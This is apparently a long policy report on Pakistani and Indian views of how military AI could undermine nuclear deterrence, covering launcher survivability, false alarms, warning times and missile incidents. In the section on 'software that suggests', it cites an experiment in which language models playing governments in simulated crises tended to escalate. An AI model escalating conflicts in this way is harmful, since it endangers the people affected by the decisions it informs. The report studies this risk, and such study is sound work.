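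Khan disputes the idea that AI brings quick and decisive victories. Its supporters cite the US war in Iraq, the war in Ukraine and the second Nagorno-Karabakh war between Armenia and Azerbaijan. Khan replies that commanders, disciplined infantry, armour and artillery decided those wars, and that none of them was fought between two nuclear powers. He also argues that every technology leads to a counter-technology, so states will probably find ways to keep dispersing and concealing their weapons. He thinks AI may even favour the defender, and that autonomous systems are unlikely ever to find and destroy targets with absolute precision.

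The worked example supports his point about precision, because a disarming strike must be nearly perfect. His point about counter-technology is weaker, because he does not say which countermeasures would protect Pakistan's launchers or whether Pakistan has them.

Khan also believes AI could make India more confident in its offensive plans and more tempted to strike first, even if the hope of a decisive victory is an illusion. India could start a war because it overestimated its software.

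Sial makes a similar point about Pakistan. She cautions that nuclear rivals may base their postures on what they think the other side has done with AI, because secrecy hides what it has actually done. If Pakistan believes the probability in the worked example is 0.99 when it is really 0.9, it will behave as if it has a one-in-three chance of retaliating. The thin public evidence on Indian AI therefore does not refute her argument, but the argument is hard to test because any Indian boast can support it, true or not. At the same conference, General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, then Pakistan's most senior military officer, expressed a similar fear, saying that advances in surveillance were eroding the secrecy around nuclear forces and their movements.

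### Whether India wants a disarming strike

Sial's list of weapons shows what India might be able to do, but most of the items on it have other explanations. India also needs missile defences and long-range missiles against China. Releasing 104 satellites does not show that a country can aim several warheads at separate targets, though India has since tested a missile that can carry them. Shooting down a satellite did not show that India could stop Pakistani missiles, as Sial suggests it did, because a satellite follows a predictable orbit and an incoming missile gives only a few minutes' notice.

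In a later paper in Margalla Papers, Anum Khan, Masood and Saqib (2025) add hypersonic missiles, cyber capabilities and AI-guided weapons to the list, and conclude that such non-nuclear weapons will give India an edge in counterforce and first strikes. Zafar Khan relies more on statements by senior Indian figures, and cites Shivshankar Menon and Subrahmanyam Jaishankar as having said that a first strike might be necessary in some circumstances.

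Several of these writers rely on a 2019 article by Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang, two scholars based in the United States. Sial, the CISS researcher Abdul Moiz Khan (2026, in *CISS Strat View 2026*) and Rabia Akhtar of the University of Lahore (2026, in *Stability under Pressure*) all cite it. According to South Asian Voices' *Resisting the Counterforce Temptation*, the article's evidence includes statements by former Indian security officials and a catalogue of changing capabilities. Abdul Moiz Khan cites only this article when he writes of an "increasing belief" that India is moving towards a first-strike doctrine.

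Indian analysts have challenged the article. The Carnegie Endowment's *India and Counterforce* (2020) summarises a paper by Rajesh Rajagopalan, who found the article's evidence unconvincing because it came mostly from retired officials and from separate pieces of technology. He concluded that India still held to no first use. A commentary from the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) adds that first use and a first strike would both be bad choices for India because they would not work and would bring an arms race and dangerous crises.

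These replies weaken the claim that India has changed its nuclear doctrine, but they are less effective against Sial's wider argument. India could keep its promise not to use nuclear weapons first and still want the surveillance that Sial fears. The promise does not stop India from attacking nuclear launchers with conventional missiles, or from attacking Pakistan's remaining nuclear forces after Pakistan has used a small nuclear weapon on the battlefield.

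The events of May 2025 support both sides. India's conventional missiles hit bases with possible nuclear roles, which shows that India was willing to strike near Pakistan's nuclear forces but isn't evidence that it planned to destroy them. India denied targeting the Kirana Hills, where Pakistan has underground storage, and the Bulletin suggests that a reported explosion there might have been unintentional.

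Pakistan also claims a counterforce option. Khalid Kidwai, the retired general who ran its Strategic Plans Division, said in 2023 that Pakistan could choose counterforce targets and that "there is no place for India's strategic weapons to hide." Pakistani papers on the threat to hidden missiles rarely discuss how India might interpret such statements.

### Disperse, build or raise readiness

Sial expects Pakistan to respond with better defences or more mobile launchers. An article in South Asia Times lists similar measures: hardened shelters, dispersal and missiles that carry several warheads. The value of these measures depends on whether they would work against better surveillance.

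More launchers help only a little if India becomes very good at finding them. In the worked example, doubling the force at a probability of 0.99 raises the chance of any survivor from 33 to 55 per cent. Getting back to 98.5 per cent would take about 420 launchers. Dispersal and decoys are probably better value because they lower that probability. Putting several warheads on one missile helps against missile defence, but all of them are lost if India finds the launcher.

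The Bulletin's estimate of Pakistan's arsenal stayed at about 170 warheads from 2023 to 2025, though the complex that assembles missile launchers has grown. This fits Akhtar's view that Pakistan is modernising to make its forces more survivable rather than to enlarge its arsenal. Largely repeating Sial, she lists AI-aided surveillance as one of several pressures on Pakistan, alongside drones, missile defence and precision weapons, and recommends dispersal, mobility, concealment and robust command systems.

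Akhtar adds an argument about the Army Rocket Force Command for conventional missiles, which Pakistan announced after May 2025. She argues that the more Pakistan can answer a limited attack without nuclear weapons, the less pressure it will feel to use them. She also expects the new command to separate conventional missiles more clearly from nuclear ones, which would reduce the risk of a mistaken strike. But Pakistan cannot fully have both this clarity and the concealment on which Sial's argument depends, because Indian software will find nuclear launchers more easily if they look distinctive than if they look like hundreds of ordinary army vehicles.

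Abdul Moiz Khan goes further on readiness, though he does not discuss AI. He is concerned by SIPRI's estimate that India has deployed 12 warheads, and by his count India could deploy up to 72 on three submarines and a force of long-range missiles. He warns that this could leave Pakistan with a "use-it-or-lose-it" dilemma, and says Pakistan could contemplate launch-on-warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack but before it lands.

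He states that he is counting what India could deploy. The submarines are also a poor example of a first-strike threat, because warheads hidden at sea can survive an attack and so give India less reason to strike first.

Launch-on-warning would be a drastic change for Pakistan, which Khan himself places among the states that need days or weeks to launch. In theory, it would solve the problem of vulnerable launchers by firing the missiles before India could hit them, but Pakistan's survival would then depend on its warning system being right. This is the most dangerous measure that Pakistani analysts discuss, and neither the evidence on Indian AI nor the 12 deployed warheads comes close to justifying it.

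### An attack on a Pakistani satellite

Sial also describes a scenario in which India shoots down a Pakistani military satellite and sets off a crisis. She writes that the danger to deterrence would be greater if India also had better surveillance and automatic target recognition. Pakistan would have lost some of its ability to watch Indian forces just as it needed to know whether an attack on its missiles was coming. Both countries might then move their weapons to higher readiness, which would leave them less time to decide and more reason to fire first.

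Pakistan has become much more active in space since Sial wrote. The defence news site Quwa counts six satellites since May 2024, the latest being PRSC-EO3. An Indian analyst quoted in The Week's *Built to watch India* (2026) says it gives up global coverage to pass more often over a band that includes Pakistan, northern India and Kashmir.

With more satellites, Pakistan would lose less of its surveillance if one were destroyed, but India would also have more reason to attack them. Quwa describes the satellites as part of a system for detecting and tracking Indian military assets so that Pakistan can strike them. India might therefore shoot one down to protect its army in a conventional war, and Pakistan might mistake this for the start of a nuclear war. This scenario is more plausible now than it was in 2020, partly because of Pakistan's own satellite programme.

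Sahar Khan (2026), in a commentary for APLN, says Pakistan is investing in AI-aided surveillance mainly to counter India's growing technological advantage. She adds that the line between conventional and nuclear forces is already blurred in this rivalry. If so, India has the same reason to worry about Pakistan's surveillance as Pakistan has to worry about India's.

### Benefits for Pakistan's own forces

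Sial considers AI neither good nor bad in itself. She sees uses for it in Pakistan's early warning, where machine learning could help process radar signals, and in cyber defence, where it could detect intrusions. It could also give leaders a better picture of their own forces. An automated support system at Pakistan's National Command Center already shows the state of all strategic assets around the clock. On visits to the Strategic Plans Division, Sial saw simpler technology used for access control, and she says strategic organisations use fingerprints, retina scans and facial recognition to restrict entry to sensitive sites. She is more doubtful about using AI in war games, because no one has fought a nuclear war from which a program could learn. She expects political leaders to keep the launch decision.

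Better warning could improve survivability the most, because launchers that leave their garages a day earlier are much harder to destroy. Access controls help protect against thieves and insiders but not against missiles. Sial is less consistent about speed, saying that Pakistan needs technology that helps shorten decision time but also listing shorter decision time among the dangers of AI for the region.

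A system that tracks every strategic asset also carries a risk that Sial does not discuss. If India broke into it, India could locate all the launchers at once, which is the worst case of correlated detection. The cyber defences she recommends would then matter as much to Pakistan's second strike as the number of its launchers.

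## Indian assessments: China, slow adoption and unintended escalation

In 1988 India's minister of state for external affairs, K. N. Singh, told the Conference on Disarmament, the arms control forum in Geneva, that modern electronics and nuclear explosives would make a deadly combination. He said that new satellites, sensors and "fifth generation computers", then the name for machines designed to run AI, were changing how armed forces found their targets, and warned that command systems were in danger of becoming "increasingly automated". Topychkanov quotes the speech at the start of his volume. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and called it peaceful, but it did not declare itself a nuclear power until 1998, so Singh was criticising other countries' arsenals.

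Since 1998 the warning has applied to India too. Indian officials have said less, though Saalman's interviews with reluctant Indian envoys date from 2018. Officials may now be speaking more openly. *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) describes a 2026 Indian statement at the same conference that puts human judgement at the core of nuclear decisions.

Retired officers and researchers carry on the public debate. Some worry that India is adopting military AI too slowly to keep up with China, others worry that AI will cause unintended nuclear escalation, and a few worry about both.

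### Five questions about autonomous weapons

Kritika Roy's chapter in Topychkanov's volume judges autonomy in a weapon by five factors, which she takes from a Dutch presentation on the law of war:

- How much do people decide? Roy says machines cannot yet match human judgement in complex decisions. Her example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 trusted his instincts over a computer's report of a missile attack, and was right.
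- Is the task offensive or defensive? A rival that faces fully autonomous offensive weapons may conclude that its best defence is to strike first.
- What is the target? Intercepting a missile requires an immediate response, so autonomy can help. If the targets are people, one small glitch could kill many of them.
- What kind of state owns the weapon? Roy asks whether the state is stable, whether its strategic weapons are secure and whether civilians or soldiers rule. She fears that some governments could pass autonomous weapons to terrorists.
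- Can anyone predict how it will behave? Software that learns may act in ways its developers did not foresee.

AI in missile defence does fairly well on this test because the task is defensive and the target is a missile. Sial, however, counts Indian interceptors as part of a possible disarming strike. Roy's question about the kind of state also reads like the usual Indian description of Pakistan, though she does not name it there.

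Roy illustrates unpredictability with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and the US stock market briefly lost about $1 trillion. Each program worked more or less as its owner intended, but their interaction caused the trouble. The analogy fits two rival armies well, because India can test its own software but can never test it against Pakistan's or China's before a crisis. It does not extend to recovery, because a missile strike cannot be undone, while the market regained most of its losses within the hour and exchanges cancelled some of the worst trades.

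### A forecast of slow adoption

Roy expected AI to help with surveillance, maintenance, logistics and training long before it entered "mission-critical" systems such as nuclear weapons and missiles. She wrote in 2020 that this step would take many years and probably another revolution in AI, because India's procurement procedures are risk-averse.

Outside nuclear command, India has adopted AI faster than this suggests. In February 2023 the army acquired its first offensive drone swarm, which can reportedly hit targets at least 50 kilometres inside enemy territory and home in on moving armoured columns, according to Joshi's ORF commentary *AI in Modern Warfare* (2026). ThePrint reported that the army combined 23 software applications to find targets and assess strikes during the fighting of May 2025. The air force chief said in August 2026 that his service was using predictive AI and digital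 twins (computer models that mirror real equipment or situations) to forecast scenarios (Webindia123, *IAF turning to predictive AI and digital twins*, 2026).

There is much less evidence of AI use in the nuclear forces. Saalman found that the laboratory that develops India's missiles uses AI to streamline the design and manufacture of the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi. Lieutenant General Dinesh Singh Rana, who heads the Strategic Forces Command, said of AI in February 2026 that "we have to imbibe it now". But NDTV's *AI Already Reshaping India's Wars*, which reports the interview, gives no example of AI use in his command. A month later Khan wrote in the APLN commentary on Pakistani surveillance that AI was not yet running nuclear launch systems in South Asia. Roy's forecast has therefore held for nuclear launch, but AI was helping to aim conventional weapons in a war only five years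 after she made it.

Her explanation also needs correcting, because procedures that delay large purchases do little to stop a unit from building something small. Joshi agrees that the procurement bureaucracy, rivalry between the services and a risk-averse culture still slow adoption, but some of the tools India has used never went through a large procurement. Rana described one that gave early signs of a Chinese move against Indian positions near Tawang, on the disputed border, in December 2022. He commanded the army corps there at the time, so this was not a tool of the nuclear forces. The CSR Journal's *Indian Army Utilizes AI to Counter Chinese Action Along LAC* describes it as cheap and locally designed. The army also built its own weather application, which it used to aim long-range artillery in 2025.

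The army was still planning its first military language model months after the fighting ended. IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026) reported that in October 2026 India presented the UN with its framework for judging whether defence AI is reliable, transparent and safe. In a crisis, it would matter whether a corps commander's home-made tool had to pass that evaluation.

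### Could conventional weapons match an atomic bomb?

Sanatan Kulshrestha, the retired rear admiral in Topychkanov's volume, worries about a different technology, nanoenergetic explosives, which are made of extremely fine particles that react faster because they have more surface area. He claims that a conventional bomb with a nanoenergetic warhead, or a swarm of armed drones, will soon be able to do as much damage as a primitive atomic bomb without the radiation. AI's main role in his account is to coordinate the swarm.

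Kulshrestha expects the new materials to double the power of existing weapons. A ten-tonne bomb, about the largest that any air force uses, would then have the force of 20 tonnes of TNT, roughly 1/750 that of the Hiroshima bomb (about 15,000 tonnes). He also cites a prediction that the same power might come from a hundredth of the mass, but this is physically impossible. TNT releases about 4 megajoules per kilogram, so the new explosive would have to release about 400, and no chemical reaction comes near that. Using finer particles only makes an explosive release the same energy faster.

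A swarm does better because many small explosions spread the damage more evenly than a large one. The blast radius grows with the cube root of the explosive force, so the damaged area grows with the force to the power of two-thirds. If each drone carries 5 kilograms of an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, covering the same area takes (15,000,000 ÷ 10)^(2/3), or about 13,000, drones.

| Weapon | What it would take to match Hiroshima |
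|---|---|
| One bomb with doubled explosive | 7,500 tonnes of explosive |
| Drones with 5 kg each, same total force | 1.5 million drones |
| Drones with 5 kg each, same area of blast | About 13,000 drones, perfectly spaced |
| Miniature nuclear devices of 50 tonnes each, same area of blast | About 45 devices |

These figures leave out fire and radiation, which killed many of the people who died at Hiroshima. For comparison, Joshi reports an Indian air force contract for 200 AI-powered attack drones. The claim about a single bomb is wrong by a factor of hundreds, while the one about swarms could be true in principle. But conventional weapons had already reached that level by March 1945, when US aircraft burned down much of Tokyo in one night with incendiaries.

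The last row of the table comes from Kulshrestha's idea of nuclear devices that weigh a few kilograms and explode with the force of up to tens of tonnes of TNT. He suggests that their owner could mount a devastating assault without breaking the taboo on a first strike. No country is known to have built such a device. It would still be a nuclear weapon, and a government attacked with several dozen of them would have little reason to treat them as anything else.

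The destruction of a city is also the wrong measure for South Asia, because Pakistan's nuclear threat is meant to stop an Indian conventional victory. A few hundred drones with a tiny fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's force might bring Pakistan close to using nuclear weapons if they destroyed an armoured division or several missile launchers. Kulshrestha is right that conventional weapons need scrutiny for their nuclear consequences, and he calls for international safeguards. He also wants robotic sentinels on India's borders, which he describes as a kind of lethal autonomous weapon.

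### Four routes to instability

*How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, a policy brief for APLN by Sethi (2026), gives the fullest Indian account of how AI could upset deterrence. Sethi argues that AI affects nuclear decisions even when people make them, because software has already gathered and interpreted the information they see. She then describes four ways AI could do harm.

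One of Sethi's arguments concerns the survival of retaliatory forces. It is essentially Sial's argument about Pakistan, but Sethi, an Indian analyst, makes it in general terms and does not apply it to India or Pakistan. She adds that a country that fears for its arsenal may build a system to defeat sensors. Her example is Russia's Poseidon drone, which she describes as able to elude defences at sea.

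Another risk concerns the command system. A state needs to be sure that its weapons will fire when its leaders order it and will never fire otherwise. Sethi fears that quantum computers will break the encryption that both assurances depend on, letting an enemy read or forge messages. She also fears AI-assisted theft of secrets about nuclear forces, and fake videos, such as one of a leader making a nuclear threat. Quantum computing is separate from AI, and she groups the two rather loosely, but her reasoning applies to any tool that makes a government doubt its own communications. She adds that merely believing an enemy might try to interfere with them raises the risk.

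In Sethi's account, faster analysis could give leaders more time to think. It could also speed up the whole conflict, because armed forces that find, track and hit targets faster may escalate several steps before diplomats have done anything. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy chose a naval blockade partly because it gave both sides time. Sethi doubts that a machine could handle such a crisis, since no two are alike and ending one takes creativity and a feel for the opponent.

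Governments may act on their beliefs about AI whether or not the technology works. A state may adopt a more aggressive posture to compensate if it thinks it has fallen behind, or trust its systems too much if it thinks it is ahead. Zafar Khan, on the Pakistani side, also warned of Indian overconfidence.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, a month after Sethi's brief, gave Indian analysts some evidence. Pradhan (2026), in *The First AI War*, a commentary for the Delhi defence institute now known as MP-IDSA, describes strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, command centres and leaders that made unprecedented use of AI. A paper from CAPSS (2026), the aerospace institute where Sethi works, says that the US system Maven cut the time needed to identify a target to under a minute, and that an Israeli system located missile launches in real time so that Israel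 could strike the launchers before they moved.

That supports Sethi's claim about speed more than the one about survival. A launcher is far easier to find after it fires, because firing reveals its position, but destroying a nuclear launcher then is too late to stop the missile it launched. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the war does not show whether any government would risk such strikes against a nuclear-armed country.

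Sethi thinks deterrence remains partly insulated from AI because no attacker can be certain of destroying every weapon, and the possibility of even limited retaliation should be enough to deter. The arithmetic for Pakistan's launchers supports her view, since even if India had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, a one-in-three chance of retaliation would remain. Her fourth route weakens this argument, though, because uncertainty only deters leaders who feel uncertain, and she expects AI to encourage overconfidence.

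### Software that suggests

Patil and Rawat (2025), in *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Systems and Escalation Risks*, focus on nuclear command. Both work at ORF, and Patil previously worked in India's National Security Council Secretariat. They distinguish automation, which militaries have used for decades, from autonomy. An automatic interceptor reacts to a signal, while an AI system sorts the evidence and makes an initial interpretation of it, taking over some of the analysis that officers used to do.

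The Indian experts see three routes to escalation. The first is entanglement, in which the same missiles, satellites or networks serve both nuclear and conventional purposes, so a state under attack may think its nuclear command is the target. The second is technical failure. A cyberattack could make a system malfunction and even cause an accidental launch, or the system could fail in a situation absent from its training data. The third is fake content that makes real threats hard to tell from invented ones.

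Four weaknesses of AI make these routes more dangerous. It can produce confident but false conclusions, its reasoning is opaque, an attacker can corrupt it without obvious signs, and it may escalate where people would show restraint. Patil and Rawat support the last point with a 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in which language models played governments in simulated crises and tended to escalate. The experiment is a good reason not to put such models in charge, but it used general-purpose chat models from 2023, so it cannot establish the "inherent tendency to favour escalation" that Patil and Rawat attribute to AI.

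Their rule for nuclear forces is "suggestion, not action". They are much more permissive about conventional war, where they say an army that holds back autonomy could lose the initiative. These two positions are hard to combine with their warning about entanglement, because the software that selects targets for a dual-capable missile serves both nuclear and conventional forces, and an enemy cannot tell which rule applies to it.

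They see no prospect of India automating nuclear command in the short to medium term, because of political and military priorities, limited resources and a young defence AI industry. But they acknowledge that India is joining nuclear and non-nuclear capabilities by combining precision weapons with satellite tracking and airborne sensors. They expect the same people and procedures to end up managing both kinds of weapon, and worry about accidents. They do not discuss how Pakistan views this combination, which is the main source of alarm there.

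### China as the competitor

Indian analysts mostly measure their country's military AI against China's. Roy begins with China's plan to lead the world in AI. Joshi writes that China has hundreds of thousands of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, while India has about 38,000, with another 20,000 due soon. He grants that smaller models can sometimes do as well as large ones, but concludes that India cannot compete everywhere and should pick capabilities that would deter Chinese coercion at lower cost. Rana also spoke at the February summit about China's autonomous and precision-strike weapons, according to Business Today's *From Maven To Gospel, AI Shifts The Frontiers Of War And Peace* (2026).

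Indian authorities say that China has launched at least three cyberattacks on India's electricity grid since December 2021. The Lowy Institute's *India's military tech leap risks nuclear chasm* asks how India might respond to a devastating cyberattack, given that civilian and military infrastructure overlap. A strike on a shared command network could look like preparation for a nuclear attack even if the attacker only wanted to slow the army.

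None of this work makes an Indian version of Sial's argument, with China as the attacker. In their briefs, neither Sethi nor Patil and Rawat consider whether Chinese AI could find India's mobile missiles or submarines. Saalman's survey contains material for such an argument, including reports of a Chinese satellite with AI that identified small objects with 95 per cent precision, a group of five radar satellites thought to carry AI processors, and underwater drones that could watch for submarines.

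China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first may partly explain this, as may the common Indian view that nuclear escalation with China is unthinkable. Indian analysts' reluctance to discuss their own country's vulnerabilities is probably another reason. So they call for more AI because of China, while their fears of nuclear escalation are either general or focused on Pakistan.

China and Pakistan are also becoming harder for India to treat as separate threats. General Sahni, who described the army's use of AI in 2025, said that China had supported Pakistan openly and covertly during the fighting and would probably do so again. If that support includes surveillance data, India could face Chinese AI in a war with Pakistan.

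### Disagreements in India

Few Indian authors would let a machine launch a nuclear weapon, but they disagree about whether India should publicly rule this out. Prakash Menon, a retired lieutenant general, urged it to do so in *India should declare that AI will not be used to autonomously launch* (ThePrint, 2023). The strategist Bharat Karnad called the article "a particularly senseless and grating piece of dross", but his complaint in *A lot of Twaddle about AI and nuclear weapons, tacnukes* (2023) is largely about minimum deterrence. The two therefore disagree at least as much about the purpose of India's arsenal as about AI.

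A less noticeable disagreement is over whether AI should advise leaders. Patil and Rawat accept AI that makes suggestions to them, while Sethi would consider prohibiting it from drawing up policy options. Her position is the safer one in a short crisis, because a tired leader shown three options may never ask for a fourth. The Takshashila Institution's *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025) instead distinguishes between types of weapon. It describes a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons as unlikely, but recommends keeping them out of every country's nuclear force.

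Hardly anyone argues that AI will make nuclear deterrence stronger overall. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control Systems*, from USI of India, an old military institution in Delhi, comes closest. It says AI can make deterrence more accurate and decisions faster, but then warns of automation bias, faulty algorithms and cyberattack. Joshi is more enthusiastic, but about conventional deterrence. Among serving officers, Rana stresses adoption. At the same summit, however, Lieutenant General Vipul Singhal, a deputy chief of the integrated defence staff, spoke of the "new burdens" AI places on command and strategic stability (Business Standard, *Command authority will remain paramount*).

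### How Indian analysts answer Pakistan

Roy comes closest to a direct reply in her last line, which says that technological developments "are not solely responsible" for the region's instability. That is true, and few Pakistani analysts would deny it. But she has already conceded a good deal, including that better detection could start an arms race or lead to pre-emptive strikes by giving a false picture of an enemy's abilities.

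Patil and Rawat rely on India's policy of no first use and on the view among its politicians and officials that nuclear weapons are mainly for deterrence. Sethi warns that countries "with first use doctrines", a wording that excludes India, would miscalculate badly if they trusted AI to deliver a disarming strike. Neither reply addresses the Pakistani fear of conventional missiles, which a no-first-use pledge does not cover.

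Joshi unintentionally offers a better answer when he complains that the army, air force and navy have not combined their data, so AI models cannot check one service's information against another's. A disarming strike on Pakistan would require combining satellite images, aircraft sensor data and signals intelligence into a single, constantly updated picture. India's slow and divided bureaucracy, which Joshi and most of the officers at the summit want to fix, therefore gives Pakistan's missiles some protection.

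## Short warning times, false alarms and false information in an India–Pakistan crisis

A crisis between India and Pakistan could turn nuclear even if neither side found any of the other's hidden launchers. Several analysts fear that AI will make a conventional fight so fast and confusing that leaders who intended a limited war come to believe a nuclear attack is under way. In this scenario, people would still make every nuclear decision but might base it on bad information.

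### The escalation ladder

Topychkanov examines this fear using an escalation ladder, a list of the stages by which a dispute could become a nuclear war. He takes the stages from a 2011 study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency and asks what AI would do at each.

| Stage | What the states do | What AI would do |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement and rivalry | Manoeuvre and send military signals | Help leaders judge the rival's moves; deploying a dual-capable autonomous weapon would itself be a signal |
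| "Hot" warfare | Carry out covert operations or surgical strikes | Guide those operations through surveillance; armed drones play a key part in attacks |
| Conventional war | Mobilise forces and declare a precautionary nuclear alert | The same, with more reliance on nuclear early warning and strategic command systems |
| Major conventional war | Mobilise completely, strike military targets and go to full nuclear alert | The same again |
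| Nuclear use | Anything from a demonstration shot to all-out attacks on cities | Early warning, missile defence, nuclear command and any autonomous parts of the arsenal all operate fully |

Topychkanov expected AI to support decisions at these stages rather than make them, and did not expect nuclear command to be fully automated in the foreseeable future. But both governments rely more on warning systems as the fighting intensifies. By the third stage, each is watching for a nuclear attack with sensors that the other has strong reason to jam.

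He also cautions that a conflict in South Asia might not go through the stages in order, and past crises support this. In the 2001–02 stand-off, India mobilised nearly 800,000 troops and Pakistan mobilised in reply, but no war followed. In May 2025, the two countries attacked each other's military bases in a four-day conflict that was too short for either to mobilise completely. *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) examines five crises from 2001 to 2025 and finds no public evidence that Pakistan began preparing nuclear weapons for use in any of them. The ladder is therefore more useful as a list of points where AI could matter than as a forecast.

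### How much an alarm is worth

Topychkanov regards two dangers as more immediate than the rest. One is a false alarm from still-immature surveillance, early-warning or missile-defence systems. He says in his own chapter that a faulty report could lead to preventive or pre-emptive nuclear use, but in the volume's conclusion he says only that a state might respond to one with force, which is more plausible.

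The chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of checks made when there is no attack. Suppose also that in quiet times 1 check in 10,000 coincides with an attack. (The true figure must be far lower, since with one check an hour this would mean almost one attack a year.) Out of a million checks, 100 coincide with an attack, and the system detects 99 of them. The other 999,900 checks produce 9,999 false alarms. Only about 1 per cent of alarms are therefore real, so an officer who assumes a fault will nearly always be right.

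Now suppose a crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 in 100. A million checks then produce 9,900 true alarms and 9,900 false ones. Alarms from the same software are now right half the time, so the officer's habit of ignoring them has become dangerous.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | Warning system | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% false alarms | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% false alarms | 50% |
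| 1 in 100 | 5% false alarms, because of jamming and decoys | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% false alarms | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | Two independent systems with 1% false alarms, both sounding | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | Two systems that always make the same mistakes | 50% |

Adding a second independent system helps more than cutting the first one's error rate tenfold. But two programs trained on the same data may not be independent, because they may mistake the same aircraft for a missile. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of checks. With one check an hour, the original system would have a 62 per cent chance of giving at least one false alarm during a four-day conflict.

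### Minutes to check

Meegoda puts ballistic missile flight times in the region at under 10 minutes. A cruise missile can leave less time if radar picks it up late. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said that when India fired a BrahMos at Nur Khan airbase in May 2025, Pakistan's military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the warhead might be nuclear (NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds to React*). A BrahMos covers a little under a kilometre a second, so by this account Pakistan had only about the last 45 kilometres of its flight in which to decide. Sanaullah is a politician and had an interest in making India look reckless, but even several times as long would be very little time.

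In that time an officer can do little more than compare one sensor with another. Asking the other side takes longer, and according to Yusuf and Zeb, the hotline between the two military operations chiefs was not working in 2001–02.

The surest way to check a missile warning is to wait and see whether a missile lands. India and Pakistan have mostly been able to wait because they keep warheads apart from missiles and would need several steps before they could fire. A false alarm is therefore more likely to make a government scatter its launchers or bomb an airfield than use a nuclear weapon, although the rival might misread those moves. Separation offers less protection if India has begun putting warheads on a submarine, as SIPRI estimates. Sial expects Pakistan to lose some of this protection too, because a nuclear weapon at sea has to be kept with its missile.

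### Does faster analysis give leaders more time?

Roy, like Sethi, thinks it can, and Sial notes that the superpowers were interested in AI during the Cold War for that reason.

Sial's own chapter treats shorter decision time both as something Pakistan needs and as a danger. Both can be true if Pakistan needs to decide faster and the danger is that an enemy leaves it less time to decide. Suppose a missile takes eight minutes to arrive. Pakistan needs one minute to detect it, four to interpret the data and one to reach the prime minister, who has two left to decide. If AI cuts interpretation to one minute, the prime minister has five. If India then fields a missile that arrives in five minutes, the prime minister is back to two. Pakistan now needs the software just to keep those two minutes, and a fault in it matters more because nobody has time to redo the analysis by hand.

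Neither Sial nor Dalir Khan, a Pakistani academic, draws this distinction. In *The Militarisation of AI and Evolving Nuclear Doctrines in South Asia*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Khan warns that AI in nuclear command could shorten decision times and lead to hasty action. He then recommends AI for early warning because he considers that use defensive, although a hasty decision would begin at the early-warning stage. Roy's argument holds only if commanders use the minutes they save for checking, which the software does not make them do.

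### Speed, deniability and perceived advantage

Sahar Khan gives the fullest recent version of the argument in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* (2026). She names four effects of AI in conventional forces: faster weapons, greater plausible deniability, shorter decision times and changed beliefs about who has the advantage.

Automated air defence and AI-aided targeting may leave a commander only seconds to verify a threat. A misread or spoofed radar signal or a swarm of drones could then give a false picture, and automation bias makes officers more likely to accept it. If they retaliate before anyone has checked, the fighting may escalate faster than politicians can respond. Leaders who suspect that a cyberattack has corrupted their warning data may also prefer to act quickly rather than risk paralysis.

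Drones are the main source of deniability, because their launch sites may be hidden or disputed and militant groups can fly them too. This lets a government avoid blame in peacetime, but in a crisis the victim may blame the wrong party, and automated air defences may respond before anyone has established who launched the drones. Sahar Khan adds that frequent drone incidents across the border have made retaliation easier.

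Her fourth effect resembles Sial's fear about hidden launchers, except that it also covers airbases and command posts.

Most of this is reasoning about what could happen. She describes real programmes, such as a Pakistani air force exercise in February 2026 that combined AI-enabled networks with strike drones, but she identifies no incident in which AI misclassified a target and caused escalation. She cites May 2025 to show how quickly a crisis can intensify.

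India struck 11 days after the attack at Uri in 2016, 12 days after the one at Pulwama in 2019 and 15 days after the one near Pahalgam in 2025. AI has not visibly sped up the political decision to start fighting. Her argument is more convincing for the period after the first strike, when each side responds to the other within hours.

Drones may also remove a way out of a crisis. In 2019 Pakistan shot down an Indian jet and captured the pilot, which put the Indian government under pressure to escalate. Pakistan then announced the pilot's release, and the tension eased. The loss of a drone causes less anger because no pilot is captured, but it also leaves no prisoner whose release could ease the tension.

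### Missiles that might be nuclear

Topychkanov sees another immediate danger: China, India or Pakistan could deploy an autonomous weapon that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and a neighbour could mistake it for the start of a surprise nuclear attack. The closest real cases involve the BrahMos, an Indian-Russian supersonic cruise missile that India classes as conventional.

On 9 March 2022 one of these missiles flew from India and crashed about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. India called it an accidental launch, blamed a technical malfunction and human error, and dismissed three officers. Pakistan summoned India's envoy and asked for an international investigation. In CISS's *Crisis by Confusion*, Zahir Kazmi, an adviser at Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, doubts that it was only an accident, and reports that Kidwai, the division's former head, considers it deliberate. An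 officer watching the missile on radar would have had minutes to judge what India intended, which the two countries still disagree about years later.

Kazmi argues that the missile could carry a nuclear warhead, because its payload is large enough and India has assigned some of the aircraft that carry it to its nuclear command. If Pakistan saw one of those aircraft fire the missile, he writes, it might rationally have to respond with nuclear weapons immediately. He adds that AI could increase the danger by choosing routes and recognising targets with less human involvement.

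The AI part of Kazmi's argument is conjecture. He says only that such upgrades are "reportedly being explored" and that Pakistan would face a more ambiguous problem if India had adopted them. His better evidence is Akashteer, an AI-enabled air-defence system that India reportedly used in 2025, but Akashteer manages defences against aircraft and drones and does not aim the BrahMos.

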